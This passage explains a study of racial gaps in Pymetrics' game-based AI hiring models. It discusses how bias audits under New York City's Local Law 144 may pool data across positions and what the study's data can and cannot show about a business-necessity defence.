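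They recommend that regulators require results for each position. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, appears to allow vendors to merge data from many jobs and employers. Such merging would have hidden the gaps in the Pymetrics data.

Whether position is an allowable variable depends on who is being judged. An employer filling an analyst job is responsible for how it treats its applicants, so comparing applicants for the same position makes sense. But a regulator concerned with a vendor's effect on the whole labour market might not want to adjust for position. If the vendor's models were stricter for the jobs that Black applicants usually seek, equalising position would remove that difference from the gap. The regulator would want both the pooled gap and the gap within each position.

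Under federal guidelines, adverse impact is grounds for investigation, and employers can still defend it as a business necessity. News coverage sometimes treats it as proof of discrimination. For example, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, says the affected positions had outcomes that the guidelines define as discriminatory.

Knowing which features of the games produced the gaps would not show whether that defence holds. The games may measure skills that the job requires, or only habits common among the employer's current staff. If most of those staff are white, a model trained to recognise people like them could learn racial differences in gameplay that are unrelated to performance. Pymetrics tried to prevent this by testing its models for bias before deployment, and outside researchers paid by the company confirmed that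 seven models met its constraints during training. Gaps could still appear afterwards if real applicants differed from the people in the training data.

Bommasani and colleagues had no independent data on how well applicants would have performed or how well the models predicted performance. They therefore cannot tell whether the features that produced the gaps were qualifications, or whether Pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps.
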